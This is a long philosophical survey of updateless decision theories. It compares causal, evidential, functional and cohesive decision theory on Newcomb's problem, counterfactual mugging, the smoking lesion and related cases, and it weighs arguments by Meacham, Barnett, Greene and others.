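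This method can give a causal agent more influence over the past than updateless CDT does, whereas self-modification gives her less. For example, the formal setting allows a modeller to count the arterial lesion among the things that depend on her policy. She would then have to give some credence to being the lesion, and CDT would recommend not smoking, which reverses its usual verdict.

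## How the verdicts compare with functional decision theory

A causal agent who rewrites herself, or who suspects that she is a simulation, makes some of the choices that FDT recommends. Updateless CDT comes closer to FDT but still differs from it. The table gives the verdicts for cases from the earlier sections. Updateless CDT has two columns, both on the policy-variable reading, because its verdicts often depend on whether the policy started before or after the prediction (or the copying of the agent). Updateless EDT ranks policies as evidence, as the evidential version of Meacham's theory does. All the updateless theories here use a prior that leaves out what the agent has seen.

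| Case | CDT | Updateless CDT, policy first | Updateless CDT, prediction or copy first | Updateless EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, forecast from a social category | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Transparent boxes, million in view | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
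| Parfit's hitchhiker, once home | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Bomb | Right | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Retro Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Baseball bets | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
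| Death in Damascus | Unstable | Stay | Depends on the prior | Stay | Stay |
| Twins running one copied algorithm | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Twins designed independently | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

When the policy comes first, updateless CDT differs from FDT only in the last row. In the other cases where a predictor responds to how the agent decides, some physical part of her, such as her code or neurons, causes the prediction. A policy theorist imagines changing that part, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of the function that part computes. Both then suppose that the act and the prediction change together.

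The two theories therefore agree on numbers as well as verdicts. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can do $1,000,000 of damage and asks for $1,000 to prevent it. She threatens only people she expects to pay, but has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, and would refuse at any error rate below 0.1%. An updateless causal agent has the same threshold if it adopted its policy before the blackmailer made her prediction.

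MacDermott and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two features they find in FDT as its inventors first defined it. One is updatelessness, and the other is a different notion of causality, in which an agent's choice has logical as well as physical effects. An agent who follows an "updateful" version of FDT, which keeps the logical effects but conditions on observations, takes both boxes when she can see the million but still cooperates with her twin. When twins each make a single choice, updatelessness makes no difference, because neither has observed anything she could ignore.

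In their own comparison, they place the policy in each machine's compiled program, so updateless CDT defects even against a twin with the same source code. Barnett instead places the policy in the source code that both machines share.

Updateless EDT differs from FDT in two rows, the smoking lesion and the social category. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But Neal's social category problem is well defined, and its predictor could sort people into categories with present technology. If the agent's policy is evidence of her category, updateless EDT recommends taking one box because that is good news about her category.

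FDT also handles the lesion more neatly than the policy-variable reading. Barnett has to consider whether the lesion is part of the physical policy, a question that doesn't arise for FDT because a function's output has no physical parts. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent who loves smoking and one who doesn't as running the same procedure on different inputs, with a separate output for each. Changing the output for a smoke-lover leaves her tastes, and so the lesion, unchanged. Since the agent doesn't know whether she loves smoking, this output controls her act only with probability *p*, her credence that she has the lesion. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000.

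### A function has no date

The output of the FDT agent's function for her present input is a timeless mathematical fact. If a predictor worked out her choice a century before her birth, his answer and hers are like the results of two calculators doing the same sum, so she supposes that they vary together. She therefore takes one box regardless of when her policy started.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a causal agent intervenes on a token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, wherever it occurs. The occurrences don't need a shared history. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that always give the same answers, and two species could likewise arrive at the same decision theory.

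However, FDT doesn't cover every early prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce, which Barnett quotes, the psychologist may rely on a gene that predetermines the choice, a study of the agent's childhood, or her responses to Rorschach tests. If he uses such facts to reconstruct how she thinks, his forecast depends on her decision function. If he has only noticed that people with the gene take both boxes, the gene is like the lesion, and an FDT agent should take both boxes too. FDT therefore needs a line between modelling an agent and merely using a correlation, as much as Barnett's theory needs one between implementing a policy and influencing it.

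The difference between the theories could matter even in cases without predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they know that they all follow FDT, each reasons that the others will conclude what she concludes, so they all vote. If their ways of deciding have no common physical source, an updateless causal agent who ranks only her own policies holds the other nine votes fixed, so she votes only if she thinks the chance that all nine will vote is above 0.1%. Under Meacham's global rule, everyone would vote, but only because everyone ranks that outcome first.

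In a companion case, a person values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen gym visits, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. An FDT agent goes to the gym because she will face nearly the same decision next week and decide it the same way. An updateless causal agent can also go, because all the visits come from one person's policy. Under FDT, her relationship to her later selves is much like one voter's relationship to another, but updateless CDT distinguishes the two because only her later selves get their policy from her.

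### Supposing what is impossible

FDT gets this wider reach by asking what would happen if a function returned something it doesn't return. Barnett argues that this makes the theory collapse. Suppose an agent must choose between *a*, worth 10, and *b*, worth 5, and her function returns *a*. The argument then runs:

1. A function has exactly one output for a given input, and it has that output of logical necessity.
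2. To evaluate *b*, the agent must suppose that her function returns *b*. Since it returns *a*, she is supposing a contradiction.
3. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction.
4. Whatever follows logically from the function's returning *b* counts, under FDT, as depending on that output.
5. So the agent can derive that *b* is worth 1,000, and FDT recommends *b* after all.

She could equally derive that *b* is worth −1,000, so the theory gives no usable advice.

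Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has an easier task than reasoning about impossibilities in general. She only needs to know things like how a predictor's forecast would change if her procedure returned something else, and people are fairly good at judging how others' predictions respond to their choices.

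The fourth premise is the weak one. Barnett proposes it as a definition because Yudkowsky and Soares never define dependence strictly, but their formula doesn't require it. Their agent has a graph, sets the output node to *b*, and recomputes only the nodes its arrows lead to. If no arrow makes *b* worth 1,000, she can't conclude that it is. So the argument doesn't show that FDT contradicts itself.

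It does show how much depends on the graph. Classical logic can't determine the graph's arrows, since it would connect an impossible output to everything, and neither can the example of the mathematicians. A mathematician who assumes that the conjecture is false is usually hoping to reach a contradiction. The FDT agent has to stop before she reaches one, and she needs a reason to stop in one place rather than another.

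Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal theorists have the same problem. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, so a causal agent also compares acts that can't happen. Barnett similarly concedes that people use the notion of causation without a satisfactory analysis of it. However, an act that the laws of physics rule out is still logically possible, and experiments can reveal what acts cause. But as MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out what a logical intervention changes. FDT is therefore less complete than updateless CDT, though Barnett's argument doesn't refute FDT.

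Barnett suggests that the agent should instead imagine using a different decision function. This supposition is false but not impossible, since she could have had a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant of FDT and think it gains nothing. If the agent imagines running another function while the predictor still examines her actual one, the prediction no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she must imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other, which again requires her to suppose something impossible.

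Barnett's own theory has an answer to this. If the predictor examined the agent's code, then had the code been different, he would have examined that different code, and his prediction would still have matched without anything impossible happening. But this answer works only where the code causally influences the prediction.

### The same program with two histories

Defenders of FDT can reply that updateless CDT avoids impossible suppositions only by accepting a serious drawback. Suppose two machines run programs that are identical in every character. Barnett's agent cooperates if the designers copied one algorithm from a whiteboard, but defects if they wrote it separately. Even if she inspected both programs and proved that they will always agree, she would still have to find out where they came from to know what to do.

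Barnett accepts this and sees it as a demand for precision, since a story about a "logical copy" leaves out how the copy arose. Barnett also treats the histories differently because students who both follow the whiteboard without error can't end up with different algorithms, while students who each choose a favourite theory could have chosen differently.

This reason doesn't apply in every case. Suppose there is exactly one best algorithm for the job, and both students, working separately, are certain to find it. Their machines then couldn't differ, just as in the whiteboard story. Yet neither design causes the other, and nothing earlier implements both, so Barnett's theory still recommends defecting.

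That advice is hard to reconcile with Barnett's reason for imagining a different function, which is that the agent's twin uses the same function she does, whatever it is. Taken at face value, this reason supports cooperating in both histories.

So each theory has an unresolved problem. FDT gives matching programs the same advice but has no general account of what depends on a function's output. Updateless CDT takes such an account from ordinary causation, but its advice changes with facts about the past that make no difference to what either machine will do.

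### Mugging with a digit of pi

Mathematical facts raise another difficulty for all the updateless theories. Suppose the psychologist in counterfactual mugging calculates a distant digit of pi, which the agent has never worked out, instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, he gives her $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would pay $5 on being told it was odd. If it is odd, he asks her for the $5. He truthfully tells her that it is odd. Suppose also that her policy came before his prediction.

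If her prior already contains all of mathematics, it gives probability one to the digit's being odd:

Pay: 1 × (−$5) + 0 × $1,000,000 = −$5

Refuse: $0

If her prior treats an odd digit and an even digit as equally likely, paying is worth $499,997.50 and refusing is worth nothing, as with the ordinary coin.

She should therefore refuse with the first prior and pay with the second. This holds for updateless CDT, updateless EDT and FDT, because the prediction depends on her policy in all three. Refusing is better only if the prior is almost certain that the digit is odd. If *r* is the prior probability that it is odd, paying is better whenever (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 is more than *r* × $5, which means whenever *r* is below about 99.9995%.

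Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one, so an ur-prior still includes every digit of pi even though it leaves out all the agent's evidence. Barnett likewise assumes an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Taken literally, both theories have the agent pay after a coin toss if the prediction comes after her policy starts, but refuse after a calculation.

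That distinction is odd for a person with ordinary abilities. On Monday, she would be as unsure about the digit as about an untossed coin, and she would gladly commit to paying in either case. Barnett's rule about ignoring what happens after the policy starts doesn't help her, because a digit of pi doesn't happen at any time.

She could use a prior that leaves some mathematics out, but she would then have to decide how much. A prior with no mathematics would be useless, because she needs mathematics to work out what a predictor's program will return. It is also unclear whether she should ignore a digit she happened to calculate last year. An updateless theory therefore needs a mathematical starting point as well as a causal and an evidential one.

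FDT can represent such uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares require the agent's model to contain variables for the values of mathematical functions, and they say only that most of the probability for 6288 + 1048 will "hopefully" be on 7336. A digit of pi can be another such variable. But the formula takes the agent's probabilities as given and doesn't specify how uncertain she should be. So FDT's account of what depends on her choice doesn't settle whether she should pay.

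### Cohesive theory and the original updateless theory

Wei Dai proposed the original updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, a year before Meacham's paper. Some people on AI safety forums have concluded that cohesive decision theory is basically the same theory. Others reply that it lacks UDT's logical ontology, in which an agent chooses the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. They say it is closer to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on the version.

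The disagreement is partly about what "updateless" means. Arbital's short reference entry *Updateless decision theories* counts a theory as updateless if it chooses policies instead of updating and then choosing acts, and Meacham's theory broadly fits that definition. Soares and Fallenstein also call Meacham's procedure similar to Dai's, but they find two ideas in UDT. The first is choosing policies, which Meacham's theory shares. The second, which it lacks, is varying the logical output of the agent's algorithm instead of the physical output of her hardware.

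Barnett draws the same comparison with PCDT. The formula for UDT in its graphical form looks just like Barnett's. However, some of the arrows in the UDT graph represent logical relations, and Barnett keeps only the causal arrows.

Neither version of Meacham's theory matches UDT exactly. The causal version differs from UDT on independently designed twins and on predictions made before the policy exists. The evidential version matches UDT in those cases, and MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended UDT to be evidential. But they add that UDT seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, so they prefer to classify UDT with FDT. They also warn that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition.

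## Arguments for and against following the policy chosen from the prior

Updateless theories require the agent to act on a ranking of policies based on beliefs she no longer holds. In counterfactual mugging, for example, she pays $5 although she is certain she will get nothing for it. Meacham and Greene each give a general reason for choosing this way.

### Theories that disapprove of their followers

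The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so we can use a decision theory to choose among decision theories. Meacham turns this into a test. He defines a perspective as a credence function paired with a utility function, and a theory can rank comprehensive strategies from any perspective. A theory is self-recommending from a perspective if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

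Meacham's test of whether a theory recommends itself covers only agents who believe that they will update properly on their evidence, keep their present utilities and almost certainly comply with the theory. Suppose instead that an agent knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. EDT may then rank "always bet on heads" above the strategy of an EDT agent, who will bet without the information. Meacham attributes this to a fault in the agent's later credences, not in EDT. He makes the same allowance when an agent expects her values to change or expects to disobey the theory.

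CDT and EDT both fail this test. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent takes both boxes whatever she sees and usually gets $1,000, even though EDT ranks the strategy of always taking one box far higher before she looks. In Satan's Apple, CDT agents end up with −9, while a strategy of taking only the first 100 pieces is worth almost 1. Both theories would pass if the test covered only agents who can bind themselves, but Meacham rejects the Binding Principle and so counts the failures as a reason to look for another theory.

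He doesn't use the ordinary Newcomb problem against CDT here. On the accordance reading he couldn't, because the strategy CDT ranks highest is then to take both boxes, which is what its followers do. The test therefore gives a causal theorist a reason to evaluate whole sequences of acts, but it doesn't give her a reason to take one box unless she already accepts that a strategy can influence the forecast.

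Cohesive decision theory passes almost by construction, because its followers choose by the same ranking used to evaluate them. (Meacham cautions that his definition assumes a rule of the standard form, which fits cohesive decision theory₂ but not the original rule.) Passing is weak evidence for a theory. An absurd theory that ranks strategies by how often they choose the alphabetically first option would also pass. Failing is more serious, since Eve can foresee her −9, which is a bad result by her own credences and utilities.

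### An experiment on decision theories

Greene compares the decision theorist to a scientist testing a medicine, who changes the independent variable and observes what happens to another variable. Greene takes the approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Game theory's usual advice is to pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is a rational one, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

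Greene describes an experimenter who can vary either the act or the decision theory in Newcomb's problem. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If she gives people different theories before an accurate predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1,000,000 and the others $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks someone can favour one-boxing and still share the general aims of CDT.

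A fair experiment must exclude irrelevant causes of success. Greene stipulates that the agents' credences match the objective chances and that their ability to calculate is unlimited. He also excludes rewards and punishments for holding a particular theory. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, we would learn as little about CDT as we would learn about a flu treatment by poisoning the patients who take it. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition because it rewards agents it expects to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do so. For the same reason, Greene denies that the predictor rewards irrationality as such.

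The experiment favours smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because giving people a different theory doesn't change who has the lesion. It also favours buying a coin in the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, where the man can pay $1 to choose his city by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict. Half of those who buy the coin survive, while nearly all of those who don't buy it die. It is less clear that CDT recommends paying, because going to Aleppo after a toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

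Greene sets two basic tests for any such theory. It should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. He thinks cohesive decision theory needs its causal version to recommend smoking, but that this version has trouble recommending one box because an ur-prior leaves open whether the prediction has been made yet. He suggests that functional decision theory (FDT) might solve this problem because it doesn't depend on dates. He thinks both theories are motivated by the idea that one should act as one would ideally have committed oneself to act, but he leaves the question of whether FDT succeeds to further experiments.

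Greene varies theories rather than acts on the grounds that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. This is attractive, but a causal theorist can answer with her own medical comparison. A trial may show that people do better if they are vaccinated before they encounter a virus, but it doesn't follow that a patient who already has the disease should ask for the vaccine. Similarly, Greene's experiment shows that it is good to have a one-boxing theory by the time the predictor arrives. Most causal theorists agree, but deny that this settles what to do on Friday.

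The starting point of the experiment also matters in counterfactual mugging. If the experimenter assigns theories before the coin toss, people whose theory requires paying do better on average. If she starts with people who have just seen tails, those who pay end up $5 poorer. Greene starts when an agent can adopt a theory, which favours paying. Someone who thinks the agent should use everything she knows will prefer the later start.

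### Initial and current credences

Several people objected to Meacham that the agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that this depends on what "reasonable" means. If they mean maximizing expected utility in the ordinary way, they are assuming that the ordinary theory is correct. If they mean following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences, because those credences determine which instruction applies to her.

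This shows that the cohesive agent doesn't contradict herself. But the complaint can also be made without assuming the ordinary theory. Meacham excuses EDT for not recommending itself to the forgetful bettor by saying that her later credences are faulty. They are faulty because they lack information, but an agent's initial credences also lack information that she has now. If missing information makes credences a poor guide in the first case, Meacham needs to explain why it doesn't in the second.

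He could answer that the cohesive agent, unlike the forgetful one, loses nothing, because her strategy has an instruction for every body of evidence she might acquire. This is a good answer in the simple version of the umbrella case, where each instruction affects only its own situation. But it doesn't answer the complaint that, in counterfactual mugging, she still counts a million dollars she knows she won't get.

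Meacham also asks why anyone should believe the theory at all. He answers that we have reason to believe it to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to this way of arguing. He imagines a smart friend who goes to a casino to play a new dice game because playing it just seems right. The friend doesn't know the odds, and assigns high probabilities to winning because that would make playing a good idea. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make a similar mistake when they start from a verdict and choose their principles to fit it. In his view, a verdict is at most a clue that some reason exists, and the reason has to be convincing by itself.

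If he is right, giving popular answers isn't enough to justify cohesive decision theory. Its answer in Satan's Apple holds up fairly well against the criticism, because Eve's reason to stop is the value she herself places on staying in the Garden. Its answer in counterfactual mugging, which is to pay, holds up less well, because Barnett defends it only through a different case, Parfit's hitchhiker.

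### Acting as though one had committed oneself

Many arguments for following policies rely on the principle that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to act as though one had committed to it. Barnett uses Greaves' Gym, where the agent can't remember whether she preregistered for the discount, to show that this isn't always true. Under CDT and PCDT, she should sign only if *p*, her credence that she preregistered, is at least 0.5.

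A cohesive agent ranks strategies that cover both years.

| Last year | This year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Preregister | Sign | $50 |
| Preregister | Refuse | $0 |
| Don't preregister | Sign | −$50 |
| Don't preregister | Refuse | $0 |

The best strategy is to preregister and sign, so she should sign now, even if *p* is only 0.1 and she expects to lose $40 by signing. A more cautious strategy, such as "preregister, but refuse if you later doubt that you did", does no better. She did preregister in every world where she follows it, so she would miss out on $50 whenever her doubts made her refuse. The formula leaves out her possible lapse because it is calculated on the assumption that she has followed the strategy from the beginning.

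Barnett avoids the problem by making policies cover only the present decision. But in Satan's Apple, if Eve's policy for one piece has no influence on what she does about the others, PCDT recommends that she take them all, as CDT does, so she can't stay in the Garden. Meacham's wide strategies let her stay, but they give the bad advice about the gym that Barnett's narrow policies avoid.

A compromise is to let strategies cover present and future decisions but leave past acts as uncertain as they really are. The gym customer would then sign only if *p* is at least 0.5, and Eve could still plan to stop. The strategy's causal influence need not begin today, since which decisions a policy covers is separate from when it starts to have effects.

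The compromise doesn't help Meacham's alcoholic, because her lapse is still in the future. Suppose she values an evening at the bar without drinking at 10 units, staying at home at 0, and an evening of drinking at −100. She is 80% confident that she will drink if she goes. Going then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78, so CDT and EDT recommend staying at home. The cohesive rules rank "go and don't drink" highest, at 10, so they recommend going to the bar.

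This is awkward for Meacham's case against the Binding Principle, which was that a theory's recommendations to agents with extra options have no bearing on agents who lack them. If the alcoholic could bind herself to stay sober, she should certainly go. But she can't, and her strategy's value is high because it is calculated by supposing that she stays sober, which she probably won't.

One could restrict the rule to strategies that the agent expects to carry out, but if Eve expects to give in to Satan every time, this removes the strategies that would save her. Perhaps the rule should treat Eve and the alcoholic differently. Eve can easily refuse an apple, and takes each piece only because it is rational according to her decision theory, so adopting a better theory would be enough to stop her. The alcoholic may accept the right theory and drink anyway. A rule could treat weakness of will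 as a fact about the world while leaving the choice of theory open, but Meacham's formula doesn't make that distinction.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* aims to keep the verdicts of updateless theories without calling the acts themselves rational. It proposes that everyone commit now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is then a matter of loyalty to one's past self, and it can still count as irrational under decision theory proper. The post treats it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with their life at stake.

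This makes the verdicts easier to accept for people who have made the commitment, but it doesn't apply to someone who first hears about Newcomb's boxes on Friday and has made no commitment. The commitment is also less obviously good than the post claims. Taken literally, it requires the gym customer to sign, because it would have been good to commit herself to preregistering and signing.

### Values that refer to oneself

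Wei Dai has suggested that updateless verdicts look bizarre to many people because the theory leaves out values that refer to oneself. Its utility function, like Meacham's, assigns a number to each possible world as a whole. Suppose a machine copies a sleeping agent, and one copy wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room. The one in the red room can pay $5 to give the other $100. If she wants money for herself, she will keep the $5. But a utility function over worlds can't represent this wish, because both copies live in the same world and "money for me" means something different in each room. If the function adds up both copies' money, paying is better by $95.

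Counterfactual mugging is different, because each world contains only one agent and the function can record what she has there. Even so, someone might care only about the world she is actually in. When she learns that the coin landed tails, she would stop caring what happens if it lands heads. Meacham's original formula uses her initial utilities and still has her pay. Cohesive decision theory₂ uses her current ones, which give every heads world the same value, say 0:

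Pay: ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $0 = −$2.50

Refuse: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

So the second rule has her keep the money, without updating the probability of heads at all.

A defender of paying could object that learning a world isn't actual is no reason to value it less. That may be right, but it is a claim about what to value, which decision theory normally leaves to the agent. Dai is unsure whether values of this kind are justified, thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable for AI systems, and doesn't see how to include them without losing the properties that make updateless theories attractive.

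### Why causes, if policies?

None of these arguments explains why the policy's value should depend on its *effects*. The post about commitment treats the dispute between CDT and EDT as separate from the question of whether to update, and one can reject updating without a complete theory to replace it. The essay *Coherent Care* argues against "naively updateful" versions of both CDT and EDT while denying that updateless decision theory is perfect. A defender of updateless CDT has to justify both evaluating policies by their effects and not updating, and the usual reasons for these two commitments seem to conflict.

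If the point of choosing policies is to do well, it is odd to keep a causal rule that does badly whenever the forecast came first. Greene answers that when the predictor acts before the agent exists, an experiment on her decision theory can't detect any influence on the forecast. Experimenters who also varied the forecast would be testing whatever produced her, which he calls an "agent generator", so a bad result wouldn't be evidence about how rationally she decides.

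An evidential theorist can run a different experiment. She groups people by what they choose and compares their average winnings, holding fixed only what their choices give no evidence about. One-boxers then win far more on average whenever the forecast took place. Greene accepts that this experiment is possible but doubts that it measures the right thing, because rational choice seems to concern what *would* happen, and because the experiment may count against smoking in the lesion case. He notes that the second reason is weaker if the tickle defence works.

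Ordinary causal theorists challenge the other half of the combination. They usually hold that causation matters because an agent can only change what her choice affects. The agent deciding on Friday didn't choose the way of deciding that the predictor examined on Wednesday, and she can't change it now. According to Barnett, James Joyce says that a causal agent may *wish* she had a one-boxer's options but shouldn't treat them as available. One-boxers usually get to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, but wishing for those options doesn't change what is in her box.

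Barnett replies that in choosing one box she also chooses to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. Joyce can grant that her choice *reveals* what kind of agent she was. Barnett needs a broader sense of control to say that she also chooses it, one in which something is up to an agent if it results from the procedure by which she decides. This idea isn't outlandish, since if determinism is true, earlier events settled her act too, and a causal theorist who still calls the act hers presumably does so because it came from her own reasoning. But the act came from Friday's reasoning, while the forecast came from an earlier state of the same procedure, so Joyce has a principled reason to say that the agent controls the act but not the forecast.

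By Friday, the agent can change neither Wednesday's forecast nor one made on Sunday, before she existed, and each matches her choice 99% of the time. The evidential theorist can also object, then, that if the match is a reason to take one box in Wednesday's case, it is a reason in Sunday's too. The causal policy theorist can reply that the agent's procedure caused only the later forecast. But the theorist has already given up the idea that only the effects of the agent's present choice matter, so she has to explain why past effects of the procedure count when equally reliable correlations don't.

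Greene's explanation seems to be the best one: a rational act is the one recommended by the theory it would be best for the agent to have. Having a theory can affect only what happens after she has it, so the question of which theory is best to have is causal, and it excludes Sunday's forecast and the lesion for the same reason. This makes the combination consistent and gives a reason to accept it besides its passing Greene's two tests. But Joyce can accept all of these causal claims and still ask why the best theory to have should decide what the agent does once the boxes are in front of her.

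Barnett doesn't avoid the problem this way. Like Joyce, Barnett rejects the argument from one-boxers' wealth because it involves evaluating the choice from outside the agent's point of view. Barnett relies instead on how reliably the forecast tracks the agent's choice. As the case of the independently designed twins showed, this reason is harder to combine with a causal rule than Greene's.
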